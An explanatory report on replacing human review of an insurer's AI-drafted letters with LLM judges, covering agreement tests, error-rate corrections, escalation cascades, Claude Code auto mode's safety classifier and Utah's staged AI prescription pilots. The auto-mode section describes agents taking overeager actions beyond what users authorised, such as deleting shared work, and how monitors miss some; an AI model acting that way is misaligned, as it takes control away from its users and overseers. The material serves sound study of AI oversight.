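The test needs at least three people and at least 30 items. Across ten collections of human ratings, the best model usually passed with fewer than 100 items when the allowance was 0.2, and in half the cases with fewer than 50. When the allowance was 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150 items. On three of the collections, it failed at 0.1 no matter how many items the researchers used.

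The six models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so their pass rates are weak evidence about current judges. The variation in results within a single task is more useful. When the models rated photographs of skin lesions, for example, they all passed on features related to colour but did poorly on shape. The insurer should therefore test its judge separately on payments, deadlines and the reasons for a refusal.

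### What a pass doesn't prove

A judge can pass while being worse than the people it would replace, as the 88 and 92 in the example show. Setting an allowance means deciding that some loss of quality is worth the saving. An allowance of 0.2 may be sensible for sorting survey comments, but it is generous for letters that can cause someone to lose an appeal.

Rare faults cause a bigger problem. If three handlers all spot the same four faulty letters among 100, a judge that passes every letter unread still agrees with them on the other 96. The judge scores 96 and each handler scores 100. With an allowance of 0.1, the judge counts as beating all three handlers.

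Calderon and colleagues found a real example among expert ratings of machine-written news summaries. For factual consistency, 89% of the summaries got the top mark from most of the experts. Mistral-v3's scores across all criteria barely tracked the experts', but it passed on consistency because it also gave top marks freely. Stronger models that used more of the scale did not pass.

Their remedy is to give more weight to items with an unusual verdict. The insurer's four faulty letters would then together count as much as the 96 sound ones, and the judge that passes everything would fail. But a result that depends so heavily on four letters is unreliable. After weighting, the 100 letters carry about as much information as 15 equally weighted ones. To get as much information as 100 equally weighted letters, the insurer would need about 650, each rated by all three handlers.

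A judge can also pass because the people are poor raters, so Calderon and colleagues ask anyone using the test to report how well the people agree with one another. Good agreement doesn't show that their ratings are correct, because if all three handlers misread a clause the same way, a judge that shares the misreading gets credit for it.

A variant of the test may suit the insurer better. One senior expert rates the letters, and the insurer checks whether the judge's ratings or an ordinary reviewer's are closer to the expert's. This is close to the insurer's real choice, since the judge would replace ordinary reviewers. The drawback is that the expert's blind spots become part of the standard.

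### Correcting the judge's total

The judge's total includes faulty letters that it caught and sound ones that it stopped by mistake. If a share *p* of all letters is faulty, then

share stopped = catch rate × *p* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives the true fault rate:

true fault rate = (share stopped − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

For the insurer, this is (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.04, or 4%. Subtracting 0.05 in the numerator removes the 5% of letters that the judge would stop even if every letter were sound. The division scales up the remainder because the judge catches only some of the faults.

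Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models. The paper's version looks different because it estimates the share of correct answers rather than faulty ones.

| In terms of faults | In Lee and colleagues' terms | Insurer |
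|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Specificity | 0.80 |
| 1 − false-alarm rate | Sensitivity | 0.95 |
| 1 − share stopped | Raw score | 0.92 |
| 1 − true fault rate | True accuracy | 0.96 |

Readers used to medical tests may expect the first two terms to be the other way round, because in medicine sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test detects. Confusing them here would mean using a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, which would give the insurer an obviously wrong fault rate of −16%.

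With the insurer's error rates, the raw total would be too high if fewer than 20% of letters were faulty, exactly right if 20% were, and too low if more than 20% were.

When faults are rare, the corrected figure depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. If the insurer measured that rate as 4% or 6% instead of 5%, its estimate of the fault rate would be 5.3% or 2.7%. If it measured the catch rate as 70% or 90% instead of 80%, a much larger error, the estimate would be 4.6% or 3.5%.

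### How precise the corrected total is

The insurer measures both error rates on a sample, so the corrected total needs a margin of error. The formula that Lee and colleagues use has three sources of uncertainty. In terms of faults, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *p*²*c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₂] / (*c* − *f*)²

Here *s* is the share of letters the judge stops, *n* is the number it rates, *c* is its catch rate and *f* is its false-alarm rate. The calibration set contains *m*₁ faulty letters and *m*₂ sound ones. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side of the estimate, with minor adjustments for small samples. In simulations, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw score almost never did.

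Suppose careful readers label 2,500 randomly chosen letters and find 100 faulty ones. If the judge rates 10,000 letters, the insurer's corrected estimate is 4%, give or take 1.4 percentage points. About two-thirds of the variance comes from the sound letters in the calibration set, because they are used to estimate the false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot set first and using the results to decide how many more sound and faulty letters to label.

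The mix that gives the best total isn't the best for measuring how many faults are missed, because that requires faulty letters. With 100 faulty letters, the insurer can measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 8 percentage points. If one letter in 25 is faulty, the insurer would have to read about 2,500 randomly chosen letters to find that many. Halving the margin would take 400 faulty letters, which means reading all 10,000 letters from a typical week.

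The readers also have to be much more careful than staff normally are, since ordinary review would miss about 35 of the 100. If careful reading takes ten minutes a letter, 2,500 letters take 417 hours. That is more than the 333 hours the insurer spends on a week of ordinary review, but it would soon make up the time if it then no longer had to read every letter.

To find out what the judge misses, the insurer needs to label letters that the judge passed, of which one in 115 is faulty. Labelling only the letters it stopped would be faster, because 40% of them are faulty and the insurer would need to read only 250 to find 100 faulty ones. But the judge caught all of those, so they don't show what it misses. Planting known errors also takes less work than labelling passed letters, but the planted errors may not resemble the drafting model's own.

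The insurer could also spread the work out. Reading 200 random letters each week would take about 33 hours and produce 2,500 usable labels in three months, as long as drift doesn't make the early ones out of date.

### How many labels a judge can save

Once people have labelled 2,500 random letters and found 100 faulty, the insurer can estimate the fault rate without the judge. The estimate is 4%, with a margin of 0.8 points. The corrected judge total has a wider margin, even though it uses the same labels plus 10,000 automated verdicts. This is because it uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, not to estimate the fault rate directly.

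A method called prediction-powered inference uses both kinds of information. It starts with the share of unlabelled letters that the judge stopped, which is 8%. In the labelled set, the judge stopped 200 letters and people found 100 faulty ones, so the judge's rate was 4 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 8% gives an estimated 4% of letters that are faulty. A refined version also adjusts the weight given to the judge, and uses only the people's count if the judge's verdicts are uninformative.

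| Method | Estimated fault rate | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw total, 10,000 letters | 8% | ±0.5 |
| Corrected judge total, with 2,500 labels | 4% | ±1.4 |
| People's count in the 2,500 letters | 4% | ±0.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, with 2,500 labels | 4% | ±0.6 at best |

The raw total has the narrowest margin of error but is the only wrong estimate, because rating more letters makes it more precise without making it more accurate.

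*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that adding a judge makes a set of human labels worth at most 1 / (1 − *r*²) times its size, where *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This limit holds for any method that is right on average, no matter how many letters the judge rates. For the insurer, *r*² is 0.29, so 2,500 labels with the judge are worth at most about 3,500 without it, and about 1,770 labels with the judge could match 2,500 without it.

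Their main theorem applies when a judge agrees with people at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model's outputs are correct. In that case, *r*² is at most 0.5, and the judge can at most double the value of the labels. The insurer's judge meets this condition, since it agrees with the true verdict on 94.4% of letters and 96% of letters are sound.

The condition means that at least half of the letters the judge stops are sound. For any judge better than chance, *r*² is the product of two differences. The first is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which can't exceed 1. The second is the fault rate among stopped letters minus the fault rate among passed letters. Under the condition, the second difference can't exceed 0.5, so *r*² can't either. For the insurer, the two differences are 0.75 and 0.39.

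Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in practice were often smaller than the limit. On a multiple-choice exam and a set of chatbot comparisons, using the judge helped less than doubling the number of labels would have, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models an organisation uses.

It does leave room for judges whose task is much easier than the drafting. If the insurer's judge kept its 80% catch rate but stopped only 1% of sound letters, it would agree with the true verdict on 98% of letters, and each label could be worth up to 2.5. Fewer false alarms would also make the corrected total more precise. Lee and colleagues give a condition under which that total is more precise than the people's count from the same number of labels. With an 80% catch rate, the insurer's judge would meet this condition only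 if it stopped fewer than about 1.8% of sound letters. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers met it, although one did on an easier benchmark.

The corrected total is more useful in later weeks, when the insurer has new verdicts from the judge but no new labels. Suppose the true fault rate falls to 2%, so the judge stops 6.5% of letters. The correction gives (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 2%. The simple version of prediction-powered inference would subtract the old 4-point excess and give 2.5%, which is too high because the excess depends on how many letters are faulty. The correction only requires that the judge's two error rates stay the same.

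### Weak judges and reused calibration sets

Those two error rates may not stay the same if the insurer changes the drafting model. Suppose the new model writes more clearly but still makes serious errors in 4% of letters. The judge still catches 80% of faulty letters but now stops only 3% of sound ones, so it stops about 6.1% of all letters. Using the old calibration set, the insurer would estimate a fault rate of 1.4% and wrongly conclude that the new model makes far fewer serious errors.

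*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how poorly an automated rating can stand in for a reviewer. In one test, judge models marked answers to biology exam questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a Youden's *J* of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

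The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, although it was the better model. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration set increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead. With separate calibration sets, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. The refined version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, by 15 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points did not include the true difference.

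Low values of *J* cause such wide intervals because the correction divides by *J*. An error of 1 percentage point in the share of letters stopped becomes 1.3 points for the insurer's judge, whose *J* is 0.75, and 10 points for a judge with a *J* of 0.1. The correction is therefore usable for the insurer's judge, but that judge could be much weaker on particular kinds of letter.

A shared calibration set can misjudge the gap between two models even when their values of *J* are similar. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, a difference that could have been chance. The two models were almost exactly tied, but the shared set put Gemma 9 points behind, and the interval for that estimate excluded a tie.

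Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model with a confidence interval, and saying whether the models share a calibration set. If *J* is low or differs between models, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than pick whichever method gives the most favourable answer. The insurer would therefore need to label some of the new model's letters before trusting the judge's total for them. This loses part of the saving from reusing the old set, but without those labels the insurer would be assuming what it needs to check.

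### How reliable the human labels are

These methods all treat people's labels as the truth. The verdicts that staff already give in their two-minute reviews would cost the insurer nothing extra to use, but they would label as sound the 140 faulty letters that staff miss each week. Whenever the judge correctly stopped one of those letters, its verdict would count as a false alarm in the calibration set.

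If staff and the judge made their mistakes independently, the judge's measured false-alarm rate would be 6.1% instead of 5%. The corrected fault rate would be 2.6%, the same as the staff's own count. If staff tended to miss the same faulty letters as the judge, its measured catch rate would be wrong too. Suppose staff catch 74% of the faulty letters that the judge stops but only 30% of those it misses. The judge would appear to catch 91% of faulty letters, because many of the ones it missed would not be marked as faulty in the calibration set.

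More time and expertise reduce this problem but don't remove it, since experts also disagree. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) asked 47 business experts to write 413 questions based on real cases and to grade six models' answers, with two experts grading each answer independently. The grading took more than 4,000 hours. The correlation between the two experts' overall quality scores was only 0.29. It rose to 0.52 when they used a checklist of specific things the answer to each question should contain. The insurer's readers would probably also agree more often if they recorded on the form whether the deadline matches the policy rather than whether the letter is acceptable.

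Arnal and colleagues also had a judge model, DeepSeek v4-Pro, grade the answers. Its rankings of the models matched an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings matched each other. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship, agreement on overall quality was 0.48 between the judge and an expert and 0.35 between pairs of experts. This does not by itself show that the judge is the better rater.

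Arnal and colleagues call this conclusion wrong-headed. They found that the judge exaggerated the differences between models, giving the best one an average of 4.54 out of 5 where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst one 2.72 where the experts gave 3.04. They attribute the stronger correlation to these more extreme scores, but that can't be the full explanation, because stretching a scale doesn't change the order of the items on it. A more likely reason is that the judge ranked the models in much the same order from question to question, while each expert's rankings varied more.

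An automated judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other simply by being more consistent. Suppose each expert's score combines a view shared by all experts with random variation of their own. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.29, a rater who always gave the shared view would correlate with each expert at √0.29, or about 0.54. This consistency helps in estimating which model is better on average. But a judge could achieve much of the higher correlation by identifying which model usually writes better answers, without detecting what is wrong with the answer it is rating. The insurer needs the judge to detect the wrong deadline in a particular letter.

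The experts' disagreements had much less effect on the totals. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient experts put the six models in almost the same order, apart from the top two. A group of people can therefore be a good standard for comparing drafting models even when any one of them is unreliable on a single letter. The experiment used only one judge, and its questions called for long answers with no single correct version. Experts should agree more often about whether a letter states the right payment.

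The supposedly human labels used to test an automated judge sometimes come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a test of code quality in which experts scored only 15 of the 54 cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The judge's agreement figures therefore mostly measure how well one model agrees with another from the same family. The paper discloses this prominently, but an organisation that buys its labels may never find out that a model produced them. 404 Media reported that OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for using AI to produce ratings that people were supposed to give.

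Even moderate copying would inflate the measured catch rate of the insurer's judge. If a fifth of the 2,500 labels came from a model that always agreed with the judge, that rate would rise from 80% to about 87%, although the judge would miss as many faulty letters as before. The insurer could make copying harder by giving readers the letters and files only inside its own software, without access to the judge's verdicts. It could also mix in letters whose faults it already knows and look closely at any reader who misses the same ones as the judge.

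## Sending only doubtful outputs to people

An insurer can let a judge model decide the letters that the model rates with high confidence and have staff read the rest. Coverage is the share of outputs that software decides without a person. If the insurer releases the 9,200 letters that the judge passes each week and has staff read the 800 that it stops, coverage is 92%. Staff then spend about 27 hours a week reading, compared with 333 if they read every letter.

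If the judge attaches a confidence to each verdict, such as 0.97, the insurer can adjust coverage by setting an escalation threshold, the confidence below which a letter goes to staff. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should leave fewer mistakes among the letters the judge decides alone, but only if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

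*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) proposed a way to choose the threshold so that the judge agrees with people at a stated rate. The judge models picked the better of two answers, and a pick counted as agreement if it matched the choice of most human raters.

The method first measures the judge model's confidence. Software can prompt the model for a confidence score or read the probability that the model gives to its answer. Both measures were too high. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model five choices by one human rater before asking for its verdict, then repeated this with examples from four other raters and averaged the results. Each run simulates one rater, and confidence is low when the five simulated raters disagree.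 This approach cut the average gap to just under 10 points.

The software then finds the threshold using about 500 comparisons that people have labelled. It starts with a very strict one, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it. A low count could be luck, so the software calculates the highest disagreement rate that is still plausible given that count. It lowers the threshold in steps, repeating this calculation each time, and stops before the highest plausible rate exceeds the rate that the user allows.

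The result is a guarantee of the form

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the threshold and α is the allowed rate of disagreement. An unlucky set of labels can still produce a threshold that is too low. Jung and colleagues set the chance of this at no more than 10%.

The last step is a cascade, which saves money by trying cheaper judges first. Mistral-7B, a small model, decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to GPT-3.5, which does the same and passes its uncertain cases to GPT-4. Each model has its own confidence threshold. If GPT-4 isn't confident either, the cascade gives no verdict, and a person can judge the case.

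For chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement, the cascade's coverage was 63%, and it met the target in 91% of 1,000 repeated tests. GPT-4 gave fewer than a fifth of the verdicts. When GPT-4 judged every case alone, it agreed with people only about 78% of the time. For summaries, with a target of 90%, coverage was 56%. When GPT-4's threshold was chosen from the observed disagreement rate, without the allowance for luck, coverage was similar, but agreement reached the 90% target in fewer than half of the tests.

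The cascade also tended to hold back the right cases, since people agreed with one another less often on the comparisons it left undecided than on those it decided. These models are now old, but the method works with any judge. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) extends it to judges that choose among several answers, by first narrowing the answers to a shortlist.

### What the guarantee assumes

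The guarantee holds only if future cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild mismatch by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. The insurer could face a larger mismatch if it set its threshold in a summer of burst pipes and a winter storm then brought thousands of flood claims under different clauses. The guarantee wouldn't cover the letters about those claims.

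The method also works best when agreement with people rises steadily with confidence. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that agreement doesn't always rise this way, even with simulated raters. They trained a small separate model to estimate confidence from the judge's answers, and this met the agreement targets more often.

The guarantee also covers only overall agreement, which means little when faults are rare. With enough labels, the insurer could get a guarantee of 95% agreement for a judge that passed every letter, including the faulty ones.

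The insurer should instead limit the share of faulty letters among those sent unread. With its present judge, that share is 80 in 9,200, or about 0.9%. But 500 labelled letters would include only about 460 that the judge passes, four of them faulty, so the insurer could be 90% confident only that the share is below about 1.7%. With 2,500 labelled letters, that upper bound would fall to about 1.2%.

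### When the judge is confident and wrong

Escalation can't help with a faulty letter that the judge confidently passes, because neither a person nor a stronger judge later in a cascade reads it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how much this matters when the later judge is another model. They used 5,003 pairs of a text and a rubric criterion, all with human ratings. The cheap judge was Jev, a model that only returns a probability for each permitted answer. The fallback judges were fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which cost 16 to 325 times as much.

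A cascade is more accurate than its fallback only if the cheap judge is confident and right on cases that the fallback would get wrong. There were few such cases. Rao and Callison-Burch checked the three language models' verdicts on 84 of Jev's most confident errors. The models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent.

Putting Jev first improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. The largest gain was 1.7 points when stronger, more expensive fallback models were available. The cascades were better at saving money. On seven of the nine sets of ratings, a cascade matched the most accurate language model for less than half its cost.

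Some of these confident errors may be reasonable opinions. Where several people had rated each item, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. The language models repeated 86.5% of the confident errors made by a second decision model, from Perplexity, a similar but weaker pattern than with Jev. The insurer would fall back on staff, who share fewer errors with a judge than another model does, but they can correct only the letters they are sent.

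The amount of work left for staff also depends on how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each of 16 AI systems answered the questions and stated its confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold for each system using half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

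Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to people and Sonnet 5 had to send 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence predicted its mistakes better. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

Chatrath and colleagues describe the accuracy of the whole arrangement as

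coverage × accuracy of the cases decided alone + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of the cases people review

They assumed that people would resolve 90% of the cases they received, but nobody measured the actual rate. So they also report the lowest review accuracy at which each system would still meet the target, which was 68% for Sonnet 5 and about 81% for GPT-5.4.

Sending doubtful outputs to people can lower accuracy. In a simulation from *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a model was right 92.7% of the time without review. Sending its doubtful cases to reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy to 91.3%, while reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. The model was already right on 93% of the cases sent to reviewers, so only reviewers who were right more often than that could raise overall accuracy.

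### How good the insurer's staff must be

The insurer's judge stops 320 faulty letters and 480 sound ones. If staff still catch 65% of the faulty letters they read, they correct 208 and release the other 112, wrongly deciding that the judge was mistaken. The judge misses another 80, so 192 faulty letters go out, 52 more than when staff read everything.

To let no more than 140 faulty letters through in total, staff can release only 60 of the 320 that the judge stops. They must catch the other 260, or about 81% of the 320. In general, the break-even catch rate is the staff's ordinary catch rate divided by the judge's, here 0.65 / 0.80.

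| Arrangement | Letters staff read | Hours at two minutes each | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read every letter | 10,000 | 333 | 140 |
| Staff read stopped letters and catch 65% of the faults | 800 | 27 | 192 |
| Staff read stopped letters and catch 81% of the faults | 800 | 27 | 140 |
| Stricter judge, staff catch 65% of the faults | 1,800 | 60 | 166 |

The stricter judge in the last row catches 90% of faulty letters and stops 15% of sound ones. It lowers the break-even rate to about 72%, because fewer faulty letters skip staff review.

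Staff could catch more than 65% of the faults in stopped letters even if they read exactly as before, because those faults may be easier to spot than average. If staff would catch 74% of the faults that the judge stops and 30% of those it misses, 164 faulty letters escape. But easier faults alone can't bring that number below 140, the number that escape full review. A faulty letter now goes out if either the judge or the reader approves it, so staff reading every letter would also have caught everything this arrangement catches. It can only do better than full review if staff read the stopped letters more carefully or the judge's comments help them.

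Counting correct decisions would hide this problem. Staff who release all the sound letters and catch 65% of the faulty ones are right on 86% of the letters they read, compared with 40% for the judge. But each of their 112 mistakes sends out a faulty letter.

The insurer could therefore make it harder to overrule the judge. For example, readers might be allowed to release a stopped letter only if they record which line of the claim file or policy shows that it is right. Staff could also rewrite all 800 letters from the claim files. At ten minutes each, this would take 133 hours, well under half of the present reading time. The only faulty letters sent would then be the 80 that the judge missed and any in which staff made new mistakes.

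### Whether more faults make readers more alert

Of the letters the judge stops, 40% are faulty, compared with 4% of all letters. People generally miss a smaller share of faults when faults are common, so staff may do better on this queue than on their ordinary work.

After a correction for false alarms, people in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* found 40% of the targets when one search in ten contained a target and 58% when half did. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, people missed 29% of the targets when targets and non-targets were equally common and 13% when targets were more common. Forensic science trainees and untrained people had similar miss rates.

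If the insurer's staff improved in the same proportion as the people in the search experiment, they would catch about 75% of the stopped faults, and 158 faulty letters would go undetected. With the larger improvement from the fingerprint experiment, they would catch about 84%, and 130 would go undetected. The break-even rate of 81% lies between the two, so we can't tell from this evidence whether the insurer would gain. People in both experiments also examined images, which is very different from comparing a letter with a policy.

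Staff would probably also hold back more letters that have nothing wrong with them, because part of the improvement comes from being more willing to say that something is wrong. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students mistook more healthy cells for cancerous ones when cancerous cells were common.

The judge's false alarms might have the opposite effect. Six in ten of the letters staff receive would be sound, and a reader who has just cleared five in a row may expect the next flag to be wrong too. The insurer could test this by adding letters with known faults to the ones the judge stops and counting how many of those faults staff catch.

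Flags may also help by showing readers where to look. If the judge writes that the letter gives 30 days and the policy gives 60, the reader only has to check two numbers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this kind of review for US food benefits, with an AI system flagging specific discrepancies before payment. In the simulation, checking a flag took five minutes and corrected a real error 80% of the time. An ordinary check of one part of a case took ten minutes and succeeded half the time.

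On those assumptions, choosing cases with a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags. The advantage held under many other assumptions, but none of the flagging or correction rates came from a working system. The flags also couldn't reveal errors that leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. So once reviewers had checked every flag, they moved on to unflagged cases, starting with the riskiest.

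The insurer could do the same with some of the 306 hours it saves. In 100 hours, staff could read 3,000 randomly chosen letters that the judge passed, but these would contain only about 26 faults, of which staff would catch 17 at their usual rate. Staff should find more by starting with refusals, or with types of claim where the judge has often been wrong.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) shows that the benefit of flags can depend greatly on the kind of fault. Judge models flagged possible problems in 120 AI-made video adverts, and company reviewers decided which were real. Of the scenes that most reviewers marked as showing the product wrongly, the judge had flagged 96%, while a reviewer working without flags marked only 38%. The comparison favours the judge, because the other reviewers had seen its flags and may have deferred to them. The judge had also flagged 70% of all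 scenes. In the scripts, however, reviewers found most of the problems themselves, and would have missed them if they had read only what the judges flagged.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Software took over routine human approvals in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and by default it used to ask the user before each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of the requests, and many stopped paying close attention to them.

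In auto mode, a model called a classifier decides instead which actions to allow and which to block. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check, as do edits to files within the project. For the rest, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the classifier checks the action again, reasoning step by step, and may allow it.

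| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, of 52 real examples | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, of 1,000 artificial examples | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by deleting shared work when asked to tidy up. The second stage removes most false alarms but also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had stopped, much as the insurer's staff would when clearing stopped letters. The 17% figure is based on 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

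When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. A false alarm therefore often leads the model to try once more and takes none of the user's time.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of requests users approved had risen to 97%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the actions were dangerous, so the rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they seem willing to object when a decision matters to them.

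An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than programmers who are. Anthropic also sells the product. But the gap is so large that auto mode would probably still do better than users who approve requests by habit.

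Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work, and because a model graded the harm.

Anthropic describes auto mode as an improvement for people who would otherwise turn off the checks. Users turned them off from the start in a quarter of interactive sessions. Anthropic says the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. The insurer's staff catch 65% of faulty letters, so they are much closer to the careful reader than to the testers who caught 13.6%. Auto mode's success is therefore weak evidence that the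 insurer should stop reading the letters its judge passes.

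## Withdrawing review in stages and auditing what is released

An organisation can withdraw staff review in stages. At first, a person approves every output while the organisation measures how often the software is right. Staff then review outputs after release, and later read only a sample. Utah has written this sequence into agreements with companies whose AI systems handle prescriptions. The state publishes the agreements and some of the results, so these pilots are unusually well documented.

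### How Utah's pilots work

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise a prescription renewal. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can exempt a company from a state rule for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. In January 2026 Doctronic, a health technology company, began renewing prescriptions under such an exemption for about 190 common drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression.

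A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic's software compares the prescription with a national pharmacy database, and a chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illness. The software then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the request to a physician. It can't change a dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance.

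The terms for review are in Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals straight to the pharmacy and physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter. A judge model also reviews all patient conversations with the chatbot.

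Phase two removes the wait for review but saves no reading time, because physicians still look at every decision. If the insurer copied it, staff would still spend 333 hours a week on letters, and some customers would act on a faulty letter before anyone noticed the fault. The insurer would gain evidence about how the judge model performs when no one checks the letters before they go out, while staff could still send a correction within a day or two.

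| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software does | Renews about 190 common drugs | Renews psychiatric drugs | Issues first prescriptions for acne |
| Physician approves before release | First 250 patients (later changed) | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | 500 patients, reviewed daily |
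| Physician reads samples | 5–10% a month | Random sample each month | Sample each week |

Legion's targets come from a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's agreement sets no such targets and lists the rate at which physicians and the software agree only as something to measure. The state seems to have become stricter since then. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical agreement rate before physicians reduce their review, and that a tool that misses a benchmark does not advance.

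Accounts of the Doctronic pilot conflict on whether the 250-prescription threshold applies to all drugs together or to each group of drugs, because the state changed the rule. The count originally covered all prescriptions. Now each group of medications moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the original rule, the software could have started renewing blood thinners unsupervised based mostly on its record with other drugs, such as antihistamines. If blood thinners made up 4% of requests, only about ten of the first 250 prescriptions would have been for them.

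Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two, but under the signed agreement physicians review all of them. The state's list of changes to the agreement includes no cut in phase-two review, so the 10% figure probably applies to phase three.

### Doctronic's early results

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months, when physicians were still approving every renewal. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of requests, and physicians thought 31% of these escalations were overcautious.

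These percentages have different denominators, so it helps to convert them into numbers of requests.

| Of every 1,000 requests | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| Software escalated | 87 | 193 |

If the physicians were always right, the software caught 193 of the 258 requests that needed a closer look (75%) and wrongly flagged 87 of the other 742 (12%). Both rates are a little worse than those of the insurer's judge model, though a physician who asks for a blood test hasn't necessarily found an error.

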